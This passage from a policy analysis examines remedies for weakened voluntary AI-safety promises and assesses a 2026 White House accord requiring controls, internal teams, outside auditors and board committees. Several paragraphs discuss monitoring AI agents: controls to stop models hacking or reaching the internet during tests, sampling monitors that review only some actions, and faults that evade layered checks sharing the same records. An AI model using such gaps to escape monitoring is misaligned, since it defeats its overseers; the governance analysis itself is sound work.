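The simplest remedy is a notice period. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. If it had to give 90 days' notice before weakening a promise, it could not suddenly lower a standard in the week of a release, and critics would have time to respond. The delay should apply only to weaker terms, because nobody benefits from waiting for stricter ones. Ninety days would rarely be enough to pass a law, though. In Australia, the binding standards took effect almost 19 months after two industry codes were refused.

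Published reasons help a reviewer tell whether a developer changed its commitment because of new evidence or competitive pressure, and Anthropic already publishes more of them than a promise alone would require. They would be more useful if a developer also had to estimate how each change affects risk and identify any model that would have failed the old standard but passes the new one. The second requirement would expose changes made to let a particular model pass.

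Requiring outside consent for changes is a stronger protection. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. The trustees can already veto the choice of outside reviewers, so letting them veto changes that weaken the policy would be a modest step. A regulator would be more independent than the trustees. Whoever holds the veto should also decide which changes count as weakening, since a developer could describe almost any change as a clarification. The main drawback, as with penalties, is that developers may promise less at the start.

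An expiry date makes someone reconsider the arrangement. But if the developer's promise is what expires, the public is left with neither a promise nor a rule. It would be better if the promise continued and the government's agreement not to make a rule expired after, say, two years. To keep the arrangement, the developer would then have to show what it had achieved.

The most complete remedy is for a legislature to enact a rule in advance that applies automatically if the promise lapses or weakens. In the worked example, the rule would cost the developer 100 and keeping the promise would cost 30. If weakening the promise were certain to trigger the rule, the developer would keep the promise even after legislators had lost interest. The lizard case shows why the trigger should be automatic, since the regulator was free to act when Texas ended its plan but took about six years.

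A legislature that can pass such a rule might hold off applying it because developers could achieve the same safety with better methods under their promise, and it can let them try without losing the rule's protection. It still has to find the votes while the pressure is high, and a later legislature could repeal the rule. As with a bond, the trigger also has to be an event that people can recognise, such as a change that the regulator has not approved.

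None of these remedies resolves Anthropic's objection about careless rivals if they bind only the company that made the promise, because a developer that could not amend its promise would still fall behind competitors that had promised nothing. An automatic rule should therefore apply to every developer of comparable models once one of them backs out. That would be hard on companies that had kept their word, but it would give them a reason to press the others to keep theirs. Amodei now wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match. Anthropic's policy contained much the same condition until February, but it bound only Anthropic.

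## Is the 2026 White House accord adequate by these tests?

On 29 September 2026, two months before Anthropic announced its training delay, the company joined a much broader commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it with President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page document is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use the new term.

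### The four layers

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes nearly the whole text. It describes four "layers of controls and audits" that each company should have:

1. *Internal controls* monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
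2. *An internal team* makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An independent outside auditor or evaluator* assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. *An independent committee of the board of directors* receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

If a model finds a way onto the internet during a test, the controls should raise an alarm. The internal team and the auditor should both have checked beforehand that the alarm works, and the board committee should make sure the company closes the gap. As National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, banks and other public companies have long used similar arrangements so that managers are not the only people judging their own controls.

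The accord's text has many gaps. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or offer a way to measure them. According to National Law Review, the accord also contains no technical standards for the audits, names no auditors, imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. It doesn't specify how capable a model must be to count as a frontier model. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and the accord doesn't specify which company's board should set up the committee.

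Critics also objected to the accord's wording, which says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for security risks. The official writes that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could ever show them to be false. The accord's last sentence is firmer. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it, so a company that never hired an auditor could hardly claim that it had only expressed an opinion.

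The accord is narrower than the White House commitments of 2023. It leaves out the commitments to protect model weights, share information about risks with governments and publish reports on what models can do, but it adds the outside audit of controls and the board committee. The 2023 commitments also included a clause under which they lapse once similar regulations are in force, and the accord has no such clause.

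### What rule did it displace?

The accord is an example of forbearance, since no statute lets a regulator accept it in place of a rule. Its text doesn't claim to replace a law either, unlike the European car makers' promise of 1998. It states only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

Politicians themselves linked the accord to the question of legislation. Duball calls the accord a stopgap in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and reports that Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House meeting. According to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), he called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress were introducing bills.

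The best candidate for the binding rule that the accord displaced is an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. A Republican objection blocked the bill, according to a 1 October report, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). One objection is enough when a senator asks the Senate to pass a bill without a vote. The bill was probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which Warner introduced with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS, 2026).

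Another candidate, the FRONTIER Act, was still before Congress in October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the bill includes many of the accord's principles, among them internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. This overlap makes the bill suitable for a clause-by-clause comparison with the accord, although the accord has at most delayed the bill.

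Neither bill seemed likely to become law soon. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The talks had stalled before the signing, so the accord can't have caused that, but it may have made it easier for opponents to leave things as they were.

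### The tests applied

The accord fully meets only one of the tests:

| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: business as usual | Partly met | It may add effort at some companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI already did or had promised much of it |
| Baseline: the threat of a rule | Unknown | A federal law was unlikely, but nobody has measured what the accord adds |
| Baseline: the whole rule | Not met | The FRONTIER Act would cover similar ground with the force of law |
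| Purpose: stated aim | Met | It names real dangers, including models that hack |
| Purpose: suitable design | Partly met | It separates checking from management, but each company sets its own controls |
| Certainty of being carried out | Partly met | The companies have the money and authority, but there is no schedule |
| Certainty of working | Not met | It has no detailed steps and no standard for judging success |
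| Share of the industry covered | Partly met | Six companies signed, but Microsoft, Amazon and all foreign developers are missing |
| Measurable targets | Not met | It has no quantities or dates |
| Monitoring | Partly met | It provides for outside audits, but the findings go to the board and not to the public |
| Price | Not met | Nobody paid for the promise, and a company forfeits no money by breaking it |
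| Counterparty | Not met | Trump signed, but no agency gained a right to demand anything |
| Control over changes | Not met | A company needs nobody's consent to withdraw or do less |

Congress should compare the accord with the full value of a binding rule, because its members help decide whether one passes. Johnson told reporters that consensus on earlier proposals had been "elusive", but a bill needs his agreement as Speaker. An outside campaigner can instead compare the accord with the threat of a rule, which is worth little when a law is this unlikely. In the earlier worked example, a rule with a 5% chance of passing is worth only half a unit, though an accord that adds nothing would still fall short of that.

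### How much does it add?

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary on the accord, argues that every signatory already operates all four layers. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to work on AI policy at Google, partly disagrees. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), he said the accord built on measures that companies had already taken, but he counted independent evaluators inside the companies and closer board oversight as new.

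The evidence supports AI Central's view for the two companies outsiders know most about. Seventeen days before the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI's safety committee can already stop a release, a power the accord doesn't explicitly give to any board committee.

xAI started further behind. It never signed the 2023 commitments, and it received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July 2026. If xAI now hires a competent auditor and acts on the findings, the accord may have achieved something there even if it changes nothing at Anthropic. A reviewer therefore has to compare each company's practices before and after the signing. An average for all six would hide the difference.

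New state laws will make this comparison harder. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California's governor has signed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. A company that hires an auditor in 2027 may be doing so to comply with Illinois law.

Some coverage overstates what the accord contains. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that the companies committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. But the text requires only "independent assessments", which an auditor could carry out in a short annual visit. Anthropic and OpenAI made separate promises to give evaluators a permanent place inside their companies.

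### Would the layers work?

The accord does address the right danger. Its hacking clause applies directly to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which the 2023 and 2024 commitments barely covered. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents since July, according to Common Dreams.

The accord's design is weaker because the auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are intended to operate. Suppose a company builds a monitor to review one in every 100 of its AI agents' actions. The auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended, even though the other 99 actions are never reviewed. Auditors of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar task, and researchers found no clear effect on pollution or accidents.

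Adding layers of checking helps only if they fail for different reasons. If the controls, the internal team and the auditor each miss 20% of the dangerous faults that reach them, only 0.8% get through. But if the team and the auditor both rely on records that the controls produce, a fault that leaves no trace in those records can get past all three. The accord doesn't require the auditor to run its own tests on the models.

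Someone also has to act on a warning. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The accord commits companies to "empower" an internal team and to make a board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed. That would help if the team could stop a test on its own authority, but the accord doesn't give it this power or require a company to hold back a model until it has fixed the problem.

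PECE, the US policy on conservation promises, lists factors that help judge how likely the companies are to carry out the accord. The accord does well on some of them, because the signatories have plenty of money, control their own laboratories and have all approved the text. Appointing an auditor and a board committee is also cheap for companies of this size. But the accord identifies no staff or budget and sets no date for any step. The former CFIUS official adds that nothing in it changes the companies' commercial incentive to keep testing ever more capable models.

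A few more lines would have made the promise much easier to judge. For example, each company could have promised to appoint, by 31 March 2027, an auditor that earns less than 5% of its revenue from the company. It could also have promised to give the auditor the records of every test in which a model could reach a network, and to publish the findings within 60 days. Outsiders could then tell whether each company had done these things, although nobody could calculate how far they would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

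### Who signed and who didn't?

More than a dozen technology leaders attended the White House meeting. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were among those who did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The chief executives of the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments.

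Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed themselves. That is roughly right if "major" refers to the companies with the most advanced models, and in that sense the accord's coverage is better than the number of signatures suggests. But the accord doesn't cover Chinese or European developers, or a small American company that builds a dangerous model next year. The accord says "every company" has a responsibility to develop its technology safely, but its six signatories can't commit other companies to that.

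### Who can hold the companies to it?

The accord contains no promise from the government and gives no official the right to see an audit, although Trump's signature makes it look like an agreement between the government and the companies. Trump called it "morally binding".

There is also little sign that officials bargained for more than the companies were offering. Earlier in September, Anthropic had called for slower development and embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. AI Central argues that the accord asks for less than any of the signatories had publicly demanded. That claim fits Anthropic and OpenAI but is too strong for Meta, since Zuckerberg had suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The president may have wanted to avoid a law more than some of the companies did. The models in which companies make promises to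 escape legislation therefore only partly explain the accord, and a reviewer has no reason to defer to the accord as a negotiated bargain.

Deception law partly fills the gap. Mehta named the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is already investigating leading AI companies, as the main body that could act if a signatory broke its public promise. Such a case would be easiest to prove when the promise is concrete. The FTC could readily show that a company had no board committee or outside auditor, but would struggle to show that its controls were not "robust". Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with problems, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

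The companies can also weaken the accord without changing its text, because they will set standards and best practices at their own meetings and can decide together what counts as a robust control. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development. Including a public body could protect consumers' interests and make the meetings look less like collusion.

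### The arguments of supporters and critics

Trump presented AI as a race with China that would probably have no second place. He also argued that the models are so complex that it is "very hard" for somebody from outside to examine them. That complexity is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules in haste, but if outsiders can't examine the models, neither can the accord's own outside auditors. Trump also said that law enforcement would catch people who misused the models, but criminal investigators usually get involved after the harm has happened.

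Zuckerberg called the accord a start and said it should make people more confident in the technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Amodei was more guarded, saying that the risks were very real and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

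Mehta defended the companies' motives more carefully. The companies want people to use their products, and polls show widespread distrust of AI. Many of their employees also worry about the dangers, partly because they see models before the public does. These motives are probably genuine. But customers can reward good controls only if they can distinguish them from bad ones, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish an audit.

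In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution is more critical, objecting in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The text supports his objection, since a company can choose its own controls, auditor and terms of audit. The two views are compatible, because a voluntary commitment can be better than nothing without being a good reason to go without a law.

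Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and is now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that such promises are enough. He told Sanger that officials had recognised this at the time, which was why President Biden followed the commitments with an executive order. Trump later revoked the order, and Buchanan thinks the federal government will need to act again.

AI Central warns of a different outcome, in which Congress eventually turns the accord into law. The six companies would then have to follow only rules that they wrote and already meet, while smaller rivals would have to pay for new teams and auditors. This is a real risk if the law applies to all developers, but a law that covered only models above a set level of capability would spare most small ones.

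### What has happened since the signing?

On the day of the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested an oversight committee of about 10 people. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under four officials: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

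According to Crowell & Moring, the Force must coordinate federal policy, consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. The firm mentions no duty to check whether the six companies are keeping their promises. Ferguson could connect the Force's work with the FTC's power to act against deception, but he is sceptical of the companies' motives. AI Central reports that he has described their safety campaign as a strategy for locking out competitors.

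Anthropic and OpenAI have both arranged for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Both had promised this before the accord, so it is weak evidence that the accord changed their behaviour. OpenAI's arrangements may not satisfy the accord, because none includes a general check of whether the company follows its own safety practices.

The accord also has no rule for whether an evaluator such as Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic, is independent enough. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer because her company sells accredited AI assessments. California's new validation process could help by setting requirements that the accord lacks, even for voluntary audits.

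For the rest of the accord, outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose. A company can appoint its board committee, receive a critical audit and attend meetings on standards without announcing any of it. The Force's report could lead to a requirement for more openness only if Congress or a regulator acted on it. The report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from Trump's announcement, but the companies have no deadline.
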